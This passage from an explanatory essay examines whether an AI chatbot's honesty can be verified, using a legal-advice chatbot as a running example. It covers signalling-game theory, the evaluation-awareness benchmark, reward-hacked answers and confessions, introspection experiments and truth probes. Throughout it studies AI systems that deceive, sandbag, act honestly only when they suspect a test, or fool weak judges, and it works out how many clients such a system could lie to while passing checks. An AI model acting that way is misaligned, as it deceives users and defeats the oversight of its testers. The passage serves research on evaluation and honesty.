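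Suppose a law firm's chatbot has access to the exact number of hours of legal work a case needs. The client knows only that the number is between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. She wants to buy exactly that many hours, but the chatbot's target is ten more. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the hours she buys and that party's target.

If clients believed exact figures, a chatbot would say 50 hours when a case needed 40. Clients would learn to subtract ten, the chatbot would add another ten, and so on, so exact figures can't be credible. But the chatbot can credibly say whether the case needs more or less than 30 hours. A client who hears "less" buys 15 hours and one who hears "more" buys 65, the middle of each range. When the case needs exactly 30 hours, the chatbot would like to sell 40, which is 25 hours from either purchase. It prefers to sell 15 hours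 for shorter cases and 65 for longer ones, so it has no reason to misreport.

If the chatbot's bias is a share *b* of the whole range, the boundary between the two messages lies at 1/2 − 2*b* of the range. With a bias of 25 hours or more, the boundary disappears and no message is credible. With a bias of five hours, the chatbot can distinguish three parts of the range, with boundaries at about 13 and 47 hours. Sobel and Crawford proved more generally, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

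Shared interests don't guarantee communication, though. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that if listeners ignore a speaker, the speaker has no reason to say anything informative, so listeners are right to ignore it. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. A speaker who wants the same outcome regardless of the facts can't convey information through talk alone either. If a shop's chatbot wants every customer to buy a camera, it will call the camera waterproof whether or not it is.

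Verifiable evidence changes this, but some facts are easier to demonstrate than others. In Sobel's example, a pianist can play for you to show that she is at least as good as she sounds, but she can't prove that she is no better, because she might be playing badly on purpose. Tests of an AI system's abilities have the same weakness. A poor result may mean that the system lacks the ability or that it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

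### Building credibility in order to use it

The client in the law firm example knows the chatbot's bias, but Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) considers a listener who is unsure of the speaker's motives. Speakers become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they benefit from exploiting that reputation. In *Political Correctness* (2001), Morris explains that an adviser whose interests oppose the listener's may sometimes tell the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lie to take advantage of it.

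A simple case shows when a hostile adviser gains by telling the truth at first. A client asks an adviser four yes-or-no questions. On each of the first three, she wins $100 if she acts on the right answer and loses $100 if she acts on the wrong one. On the last, the stake is $1,000. She thinks the adviser is probably friendly. She learns the truth after each decision and stops listening once she catches a lie. A hostile adviser gains whatever she loses, and vice versa.

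An adviser that lies on the first question gains only $100. One that tells the truth three times loses $300 and then gains $1,000, for a net gain of $700. A hostile adviser therefore begins with three true answers, as a friendly one does, and the client learns nothing about its motives by checking them. The adviser doesn't need to recognise a test, because it expects the client to check every answer. In the formula, *r* is 1 until the last question.

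If all four questions are worth $100 each, the hostile adviser has no reason to wait before lying. Each true answer costs it $100, and the most it can gain by waiting is one successful lie worth $100. So it lies on the first question, and the client finds out. With only two questions, it tells the truth first only if the second is worth more than twice as much as the first.

This strategy makes sense only for an adviser whose goals last through all the questions. A chatbot whose goals were limited to the current conversation would gain nothing from a reputation among later clients.

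An honest adviser can have a reason to mislead too. Morris imagines an investor whose financial adviser either shares his interests or secretly wants to offload a stock. Suppose the adviser's information is right 90 per cent of the time, buying and not buying are equally likely to be the better choice, and the investor thinks the adviser is as likely to be biased as honest. At their last meeting, a biased adviser always says "buy", while an honest one says what she thinks. If the investor hears "don't buy", he knows the adviser is honest and can be 90 per cent confident in the advice, but if he hears "buy", he can be only 63 per cent confident.

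On earlier occasions, saying "buy" damages the adviser's reputation even when the advice proves right, because biased advisers say it more often. An honest adviser who wants the investor to listen later may therefore say "don't buy" against her judgement. Morris shows that if she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. This is a problem for the formula, which relies on a sincere speaker answering the same way whether or not anyone checks. A system that mostly aims to help people might still give examiners the answer that looks safest if it expects them to distrust the true one.

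### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary conversations and coding sessions. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether the interaction seemed to serve a practical task or to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of those answers that pointed to a test.

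Scores separated the two kinds of transcript fairly well. The AUROC, here the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues report that Joe Needham and colleagues, using an earlier benchmark in 2025, found an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 when the model acted as an agent.

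Comparisons between models are less certain than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions that brought out one model's awareness could understate another's AUROC by up to 0.08. The source of the ordinary conversations also mattered, because all the models they compared judged conversations answered by Claude to be more like real use than those answered by GPT or Gemini models. The ordinary conversations also came from public collections, which probably differ from what any one company's users send.

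A strategic system can choose how suspicious it has to be before it tells the truth, so an AUROC of 0.89 doesn't mean that *r* is 0.89. If it tells the truth at the slightest suspicion, it will pass nearly every check, but it will also tell many real clients the truth because it mistakes them for testers. The table shows this trade-off for a system whose levels of suspicion in tests and in real use follow two bell curves of equal width. The figures are the share of real clients it could lie to.

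| Share of checks it passes (*r*) | AUROC 0.76 | AUROC 0.89 | AUROC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 39% | 67% | 98% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 28% | 83% |
| 0.999 | 2% | 9% | 58% |

A strategic system with the AUROC of the best model in the study could pass 99 per cent of checks and still lie to more than a quarter of its clients. The lawyers would need 458 clean checks to multiply the odds of sincerity by 100. If models learn to tell tests from real use almost perfectly, as in the last column, a system could lie to most clients and still pass 999 checks in 1,000. The bell curves are an assumption, which affects the bottom row most because those results depend on the few tests that look most like real use.

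*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes an attempt by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to make its tests harder to recognise by building a more realistic version of the software that surrounds a model during a test. When a model did ordinary coding tasks in it and then judged its own transcripts, it could hardly tell them from the institute's real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. But when the tasks gave the model a chance to sabotage research, every model the institute tested judged the transcripts to be more test-like than real use. The new software did help, because the same scenarios were easier to recognise in Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. The opportunity to do serious harm may itself reveal the test, because such opportunities rarely come up in ordinary coding.

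### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is not a sign of insincerity, because a sincere system may recognise every test and still give the same answers it would give anyone else. In the formula, *r* describes how the chatbot would behave if it were strategic. A high *r* makes a clean record weak evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't make insincerity more likely than it was before the checks.

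Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they do so unprompted. They treat their results as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers have checked. A strategic system would have good reason to pretend it couldn't recognise tests, so the measurement is least trustworthy for strategic systems, which matter most here.

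Some models do bring up the possibility of a test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite research by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs on some tests. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent in the course of training. These rates are lower limits, because a model can recognise a test and not mention it. Models that don't reason in writing commented on being tested in less than 1 per cent of cases, without obviously behaving as if they were unaware. (Whether monitoring written reasoning can fill this gap is a question for later.)

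The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Several groups have done this, and models' behaviour on safety tests changed as a result. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported such effects in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, in 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7. These experiments don't give a value of *r* or show that the model was trying to mislead anyone.

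A model that recognises a test can also behave worse than usual. If it concludes that the situation is simulated and nobody will be harmed, it may do something it wouldn't do to a real person. So a failed test is also imperfect evidence about ordinary use, although a developer has good reason to act on it.

Suppose a developer postpones a release because its new model went beyond its instructions in internal tests. The developer can take this result seriously without knowing how well the model recognises tests. If the model had passed, the developer would need to know this before using the results as evidence that the model was safe to release.

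### Auditing answers after the fact

The lawyers in Bogotá can avoid much of the problem by checking a random sample of answers the chatbot has already given to clients. If they choose the sample afterwards, nothing in a client's question can reveal whether they will check the reply, so the chatbot can't be truthful only in the conversations they audit.

In the formula, *r* becomes the share of ordinary answers in which a strategic chatbot tells the truth, so the lawyers don't need to know how good it is at recognising tests. If the chatbot lies to every client, *r* is 0 and the first audited answer exposes it. If it lies to 28 per cent of them, like the system in the table that passes 99 per cent of the lawyers' test questions, *r* is 0.72 and 15 clean audits multiply the odds of sincerity by more than 100.

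A chatbot that knows about the audits may still change its behaviour. If the lawyers audit a share *a* of its answers, a lie pays only when

(1 − *a*) × gain from an undetected lie > *a* × loss if detected.

With 5 per cent of answers audited, a lie is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds one nineteenth of the loss from being caught. A strategic chatbot that would lose its place at the centre after one lie might therefore answer all routine questions truthfully and lie only when a great deal is at stake. Clients with routine questions would get true answers, but the lawyers would be wrong to infer that the chatbot is sincere. Morris calls the improvement in a biased adviser's behaviour the discipline effect, and what the listener learns about the adviser's type the sorting effect. When discipline succeeds, the listener can be left with very little evidence of the adviser's type.

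Random audits also tend to miss rare cases. If a lie would be worth the risk in only one answer in 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including such an answer. The lawyers would have to audit about 30,000 answers to have a 95 per cent chance. They can do better by auditing every answer that involves a large sum or a client's freedom, if they can identify these cases. But an audit takes place after the client has acted, when a single lie may already have done the damage.

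Companies that run chatbots already collect a lot of data on ordinary use, but most of it can't replace an audit. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that figures such as clicks, task completion and how many users return measure whether the system serves the company's goals, but not whether it helps users verify what they are told. A client who misses a deadline because of a false answer may have been satisfied with the conversation.

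### Replaying real questions

Testers can't audit ordinary use of a system that has no users yet, but they can give it questions that clients asked an older chatbot. This should lower *r*, because the wording, spelling mistakes and muddled facts are real. The UK institute's results with ordinary coding tasks suggest that a careful imitation can come quite close to real use.

Longer conversations are harder to replay because they contain the older model's replies. Researchers at OpenAI proposed removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the new model rewrite it. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing up to nine of the final messages. Conversations that started with Claude still looked more like real use than those that started with GPT or Gemini models, and replacing more messages did not steadily shrink the gap. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the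 same family of models where possible.

Old questions also can't cover situations no client has been in yet. Testers have to invent those, and the institute's sabotage scenarios show that models tend to recognise an invented opportunity for serious harm as a test. A tester might try to implant the belief that the model isn't being tested, but Sutradhar and Roger could not yet show that a model held such a belief.

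### Questions that nobody can answer yet

A test question is often easy to recognise because somebody plainly has the answer already. The lawyers can avoid this by asking how a court will rule next month and waiting for the judgment. Nobody has the answer yet, and a client might well ask the same question, so the chatbot is probably less likely to recognise it as a test. But the chatbot can foresee that the judgment will expose a bad forecast, which gives it a reason to be honest that it wouldn't have on a question nobody will ever settle.

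Each forecast is weaker evidence, because sincere speakers often get forecasts wrong. Suppose a sincere chatbot predicts 80 per cent of rulings correctly. A strategic one has the same knowledge but reverses its prediction in the 10 per cent of cases where it doesn't recognise a check, so it is right 74 per cent of the time. If the chatbot is sincere, the lawyers will need about 465 rulings on average to multiply the odds of sincerity by 100, compared with 44 checks when the right answer was certain.

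They would also learn mostly about questions that courts decide quickly. A chatbot could be honest about next month's rulings and dishonest about whether a client should accept a settlement, because if she accepts, nobody will find out what would have happened had she refused.

### Raising the stakes

If a system might be waiting for a better opportunity to lie, testers can vary how much it would gain from lying. In the example of the four questions, the hostile adviser lied at once when every stake was the same, but hid its motives when a much larger stake was still to come. Large stakes early on therefore reveal more than a long series of small ones. They lower *r* because a strategic system gives up more by continuing to tell the truth.

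Unfortunately, careful employers do the opposite. They usually start new advisers on minor decisions and give them more important ones as they prove themselves. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied a related problem in which the person receiving the advice has the hidden bias. They found that when the possible conflict of interest is large, both sides do best if the stakes start small and grow. A biased receiver then behaves well because larger decisions lie ahead, so the adviser can keep giving honest information. The greater the possible bias, the smaller the first stakes should be and the faster they should grow.

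Starting small can therefore produce a long run of good behaviour from somebody who is biased. This helps a centre that wants correct answers while the stakes are low, and it limits the damage from an early lie. It is much less useful for deciding whether to trust the chatbot with something important, because the good behaviour may last only while higher stakes are still to come.

Testers can't freely create large stakes either. A failed test with real stakes does real harm, while a system given simulated stakes may recognise the simulation or may not think it is likely enough to succeed. UK AISI acknowledges that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its current methods might miss this. For an irreversible decision that comes up once every several years, the lawyers will have no record of how the chatbot did on comparable questions. Even if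 it has answered many small questions correctly, they should have someone who doesn't rely on the chatbot confirm its answer before anyone acts on it.

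## Can a system vouch for its own beliefs and its own honesty?

A client of the legal advice centre in Bogotá could ask the chatbot whether it is being honest with her. A lying chatbot and a sincere one would both say yes, so she has no more reason to trust that answer than its others.

An admission is stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose the chatbot says it has been steering clients towards a law firm that pays for referrals. If 5 per cent of chatbots that do this would admit it, and 0.1 per cent of those that don't would falsely admit it, the admission multiplies the odds that the chatbot is steering clients by 50. A denial reduces those odds by only about 5 per cent.

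A system's statements about itself depend on the same two links as its statements about cameras, competence and sincerity. Competence here means access, the ability to find out what state it is in. Sincerity requires that neither its aims nor its training give it a reason to misreport that state. Its statements about itself are informative to the extent that both links hold, and researchers have mostly studied the two separately.

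### What would count as introspection

A system can be right about itself without examining itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions the philosopher Alex Byrne's view that people can answer "Do I believe the deadline has passed?" by thinking about the deadline. A chatbot that did the same would usually report its belief correctly, but "yes, I believe that" would add nothing to its answer about the deadline. A chatbot may also repeat what it learned about itself in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model without inspecting itself.

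Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, and the fever helped to cause her report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore require privileged self-access, meaning the system's way of learning about its own state must be more reliable than any method that would take an outsider no more effort.

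They tested this on a language model's sampling temperature. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real temperature was. Models also judged their own sentences no better than other models did, and neither did better than chance. But temperature acts on the scores after the network has computed them, so failing to report it doesn't show that models lack access to states inside the network.

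Lindsey also requires that the state influence the report inside the network, not through words the model has already written, and that the model register the state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to output the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about", a standard way to answer the question, and then finish with "love" without having registered anything beforehand.

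### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared what a model can tell about itself with what another model can learn about it from examples. A typical question gave the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second character of the model's continuation. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions asked whether the model's answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

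Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They also repeated this with the models' roles swapped. The first two rows of the table give the results on question sets that were not in the training data.

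| Behaviour to predict | Predicted by the model itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's short replies | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o's short replies | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Whether a hint or "Are you sure?" would sway Llama | 74.5% | 76.5% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did, and more examples did not close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have stayed closer to the old behaviour.

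Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally works out the reply it would give and then bases its prediction on that. This would explain why models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a long text is hard to work out in advance. The last row of the table matters most for honesty, because a client would like to know whether the chatbot's answer would change if she sounded doubtful. Llama was no better than an outsider at predicting this.

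There is a simpler explanation for some advantages of this kind. A model always resembles itself more than it resembles another model, so its answers may fit its own behaviour best even without any inward access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared models with close relatives, including copies that differ only in the random numbers with which training began. For two sentences, *S*₁ and *S*₂, they measured a model's preference directly as

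log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the sentence. They then asked the model which was the better English sentence and measured its preference among the possible answers in the same way.

They did this with 21 models. Once they accounted for how similar two models were, a model's stated preferences tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked another model's. Even within a single model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, so they had the relevant knowledge, but their answers were not reports of the probabilities that guide their writing. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. Binder's models were trained in self-prediction and these were not, so such training may create introspective access that models otherwise lack.

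### Changing a state and asking about it

Researchers can also put a known state into a model and see whether the model reports it. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, built an activation pattern for each of 50 words. For "dust", he recorded a Claude model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added a pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed a thought before the word appeared in its reply, and then identify the concept.

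At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions that it would normally answer with no, which suggests that they did not simply make it say yes to anything.

The model gave no false alarms in 100 trials, so the rule of three puts its false-alarm rate below about 3 per cent. A "yes" from this model would therefore raise a 50 per cent probability of an injection to at least 87 per cent. A "no" would lower that 50 per cent only to about 44 per cent, assuming the model says "no" in all its unsuccessful trials. In one unsuccessful trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

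In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) traced a model's detection of injections to a circuit that produces a denial by default, unless evidence of an injection suppresses it. They found that this circuit emerges when developers train models on people's preferences. A model's denial may therefore be little more than its default answer.

Lindsey also tested whether a model can distinguish words it intended to write from words inserted into its reply. He inserted an out-of-place "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, and the model then called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. The model apparently consulted its earlier state, which is some evidence that it can access that state, but its claim about its intention was false because Lindsey had altered the state.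 The models also embellished their reports. One called an injected thought "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm.

A correct "yes" might also mean only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but its activations were left alone. Four models with downloadable weights often reported injections in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish injections from prompting. A simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large could detect injections without representing the model's own state. Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect that something has happened without being able to identify the injected concept.

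Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment on beliefs. Other researchers had given models false evidence against facts they knew, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome. Those researchers used the models' activations to measure the strength of the competing beliefs, sorted the results into three groups and had the models predict the group. On one of these measures, Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time, while a simple classifier given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 per cent of the time. Llama's accuracy therefore doesn't show that it consulted its beliefs.

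### A state that changes behaviour but not reports

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a pattern that earlier researchers had found in models' activations, which separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. When Ferrara injected this pattern into Qwen2.5-32B and offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials, compared with 16 to 29 per cent with the pattern for sadness.

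Ferrara then injected the pain pattern and others into three models while they did neutral tasks, and asked them whether anything had changed and, if so, what. The injection also affected the models' writing, and a model might have guessed the answer from its own words, so Ferrara compared each report with one the model gave when it saw only that text. In the two smaller models, the injected state improved reports by less than 2.5 percentage points in 106 of 108 conditions. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with an injection. Keeping the pattern active while the model answered made little difference.

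A probe at the point where the report began could distinguish pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, so the information was there. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had found the same gap in eight models with other kinds of interference.

"Pain" may be the wrong name for the pattern. It made the models' writing self-critical, with words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but none of the 160 completions contained words for physical pain. A model that didn't say "pain" may therefore have been right. But the models also rarely reported any change, which is a failure whatever the pattern is called. They are smaller and older than Claude Opus 4.1, so their failure is compatible with its 20 per cent success rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

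### Rewarding a model for confessing

Even a system with good access may hide a fault if admitting it would be penalized. Developers usually train a model with a single reward for answers that are correct, helpful and pleasing, so concealing a shortcut can earn a higher reward than admitting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove that incentive from training.

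After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone, and the score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore earn a reward for admitting it and still keep the reward it gained by cheating. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the informer turns himself in and keeps the proceeds.

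In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence, as if it had counted the words, but the numbers were wrong. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement. A confession like this is more useful than a general assurance of honesty because it names a particular fault, which the user can check by counting the words.

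OpenAI reports that, on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, not of violations, so the share of violations that the model confessed depends on how often it misbehaved. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that the model never confessed to something it hadn't done.

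| Violations per 1,000 answers | Confessed | Not confessed | Share of violations confessed | Violations among answers without a confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 456 | 44 | 91% | 8.1% |
| 200 | 156 | 44 | 78% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 56% | 4.7% |

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed violations to ambiguous instructions or to the model not realising it had made a mistake. If so, the model missed these violations because it didn't recognise them, and a better incentive can't fix that.

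The researchers also trained a model with a weak judge, which the model learned to fool in its main answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. The judge of the confessions was just as weak, but the confessions became more honest, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its violations. Admitting the violations was apparently the easiest way to score well on the confessions. This supports OpenAI's central assumption that giving a true account with evidence is easier for a model than inventing one that convinces a judge.

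That assumption is most doubtful when the false account is very short. A comment on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* points out that if a system says "this is fine", a judge has to check the whole answer to verify this. The confession then saves no work, and a model that can predict what its judge will miss could earn the reward by staying silent about it. The commenter accepts that confessions can reveal faults people would have overlooked, as long as models are bad at predicting what the judge will miss.

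Separate rewards also remove the penalty for honesty only during training. A chatbot with lasting goals could still have a reason not to confess to lying if the centre in Bogotá would replace it for doing so. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept, tested on a limited scale, that reveals bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it.

### Training on what can be checked

People usually find out whether someone is in pain by asking. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) want to make asking work for AI systems too. They accept that what current models say about their feelings is spurious. They propose training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, in the hope that the models develop something like introspection and then use it on questions researchers can't check, such as whether a model is suffering.

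They also propose ways to test whether this has worked. A model's reports should be consistent across contexts and between similar models. The model should also be confident in its reports and stand by them when challenged. Researchers should also compare the reports with what they find inside the network. Agreement between similar models is the weakest of these tests, because models with similar training may say the same thing about feelings whether or not they have any.

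Two of the experiments already described tested whether training a model to report on itself also improves self-reports it wasn't trained on. Binder and colleagues found that training in self-prediction did not consistently help models on other tests of self-knowledge, apart from one that closely resembled the training. Ferrara trained models to report injected states, using conversations whose text was the same in every condition, so that the answer could come only from the activations. The two smaller models reported the same states perfectly on new tasks. When Ferrara trained models on some states and tested them on others, they reported many of the new states as "nothing" and mostly gave the rest the name of a similar state from the training.

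If reports of feelings worked like this, a model that had learned to report its uncertainty and its plans might describe a feeling as uncertainty, or not mention it. Researchers could detect such an error or omission with an injected state because they know what they injected, but they would have nothing to compare a report of a feeling with.

Training can also encourage a model to misreport its states, since developers often train models to say that an AI has no feelings. Ferrara tested Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of added weights, that removes this denial. Even with the adapter, the 7B model didn't name the injected state, and it tended to choose a non-emotional answer in every condition, including the one without an injection.

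### Believing a chatbot about history but not about itself

*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) argues that people apply a double standard to chatbots. On matters of fact, they argue with a chatbot, accept its corrections and rely on what it says. When it gives the date of the Battle of Hastings, nobody objects that it is "just saying that". But when it says that it finds a problem interesting, people dismiss this without considering it. They do take seriously some self-reports that are useful and create no moral obligations, such as "I'm uncertain about this claim".

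People also tend to accept a chatbot's denial of feelings but attribute its claims of feelings to training, although training could produce either. Petruzella points to patients with depersonalisation disorder, who say they feel like automatons though they plainly still have experiences, so a sincere denial can be wrong. Petruzella concludes only that listeners should weigh such statements instead of rejecting them as a class, not that chatbots have feelings or that listeners should believe them.

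One reply is that a record in one field doesn't carry over to another, since we trust a mathematician about mathematics but not about cooking. Petruzella answers that people say a chatbot has no feelings to report, not that its record on feelings is poor. This is a fair criticism of those people, but a listener can object more modestly that the chatbot has no record on feelings. Three hundred correct answers about labour law are hardly any evidence about whether it enjoys its work.

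Another defence of the double standard is that chatbots learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Petruzella objects that they learned history the same way. But historians wrote about the same battle that the chatbot describes, while diaries and novels describe the feelings of their authors and characters, not the chatbot's. Petruzella accepts this difference but responds that human reports of pain have no outside source to support them either. We believe other people because we assume they have access to their own feelings and because they are built like us.

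The dispute is then about whether a chatbot has similar access to its own states. Experiments can partly answer that, and so far they have found such access on a few tasks and not on many others. This is a good reason to give a chatbot's reports of feelings much less weight than the historical dates it gives, but not to decide in advance that no evidence could count. Petruzella proposes that researchers say beforehand which observations would change their minds, compare self-reports with behaviour and internal states, and repeat the assessment when the system changes.

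Researchers should treat a chatbot's denials and affirmations alike. If training makes a chatbot deny having feelings in 99 conversations out of 100 whether or not it has any, its denial is not evidence either way. The same is true of a claim to have feelings from a chatbot trained to make that claim regardless.

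## Can readings of a system's internal states replace a track record?

In Ferrara's experiments, models rarely reported an injected state even though a probe could identify it almost perfectly from their activations. A tester might therefore read a model's activations instead of relying on its report. If a probe could show that a chatbot disbelieves what it has just told a client, the tester would catch the lie without looking up the law.

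Even a perfect lie detector would show only whether the chatbot believes what it says. If the chatbot sincerely says that the client has missed her deadline, she still needs to know how often its beliefs about deadlines are right. A detector could replace at most the part of a track record that concerns honesty.

### How a probe becomes a lie detector

Levinstein and Herrmann explain how researchers build a probe from labelled statements. The same steps work for labelled answers:

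1. Testers collect statements and label each one true or false, or collect answers and label each one honest or deceptive.
2. They run each text through the language model and record its activations, usually the list of numbers for the last word at one layer. Information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the numbers for the first word can't reflect the whole statement.
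3. They fit a classifier that predicts the labels from the numbers.
4. They record the same numbers when the model answers a new question, and treat the answer as a suspected lie if the classifier's output passes some threshold.

The simplest classifier multiplies each number in the list *h* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

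Fitting the classifier means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best reproduce the labels. The classifier receives only the numbers, not the words.

A probe that reproduces the labels may have learned what is true, what the model believes or merely what sounds true. All three agree on "Paris is in France", but they differ for the shop's chatbot with the outdated product page, which believes that a leaking camera is waterproof. Its statement is false and sounds plausible, but the chatbot believes it, so it isn't a lie and a lie detector should not flag it.

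Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the difference between truth and belief with a man who forecasts share prices by reversing his uncle's predictions, which are always wrong. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his uncle, but they aren't what his uncle believes. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information that the model doesn't use in its own answers.

A classifier trained to detect true statements can learn to detect what merely sounds true. Similarly, an image classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand may call a cow on sand a camel. A probe might learn to recognise statements that are both true and written in the style of Wikipedia, since the settled facts that testers can label are often written that way.

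### Early probes and the word "not"

In a 2023 paper, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained and tested probes on 6,084 true and false statements, such as the false claim that the hyena has a freshwater habitat. The statements covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning about one subject. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with the model LLaMA 30b, their probes were right 69 to 88 per cent of the time on these six subjects.

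These probes failed on negated sentences as simple as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on affirmative statements classified 37 to 41 per cent of the negated scientific facts correctly, worse than guessing. The researchers then trained new probes on the affirmative version of every fact in the test, together with 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

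Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. They gave the model a statement and its negation, and trained a probe to give the two opposite verdicts. If *p*⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and *p*⁻ its output for the negation, training minimises

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy of over 80 per cent on many sets of questions, slightly better than the models' own answers. This raised hopes of finding cases where a model represents a statement as true but outputs that it is false.

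But a probe can satisfy the formula perfectly by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Levinstein and Herrmann got close to this result when they tried the method on simple facts. At one layer, the probe's output averaged 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, and it was right only 57 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to hide the grammatical form, but the same adjustment didn't prevent this problem.

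A better adjustment might remove the influence of "not", but consistency alone still wouldn't identify truth. Any statement is either both true and commonly believed, or it isn't, so the probabilities of these two possibilities also add up to 1. A probe that tracked that property would be just as consistent as one that tracked truth.

### Detectors that work on one kind of lie

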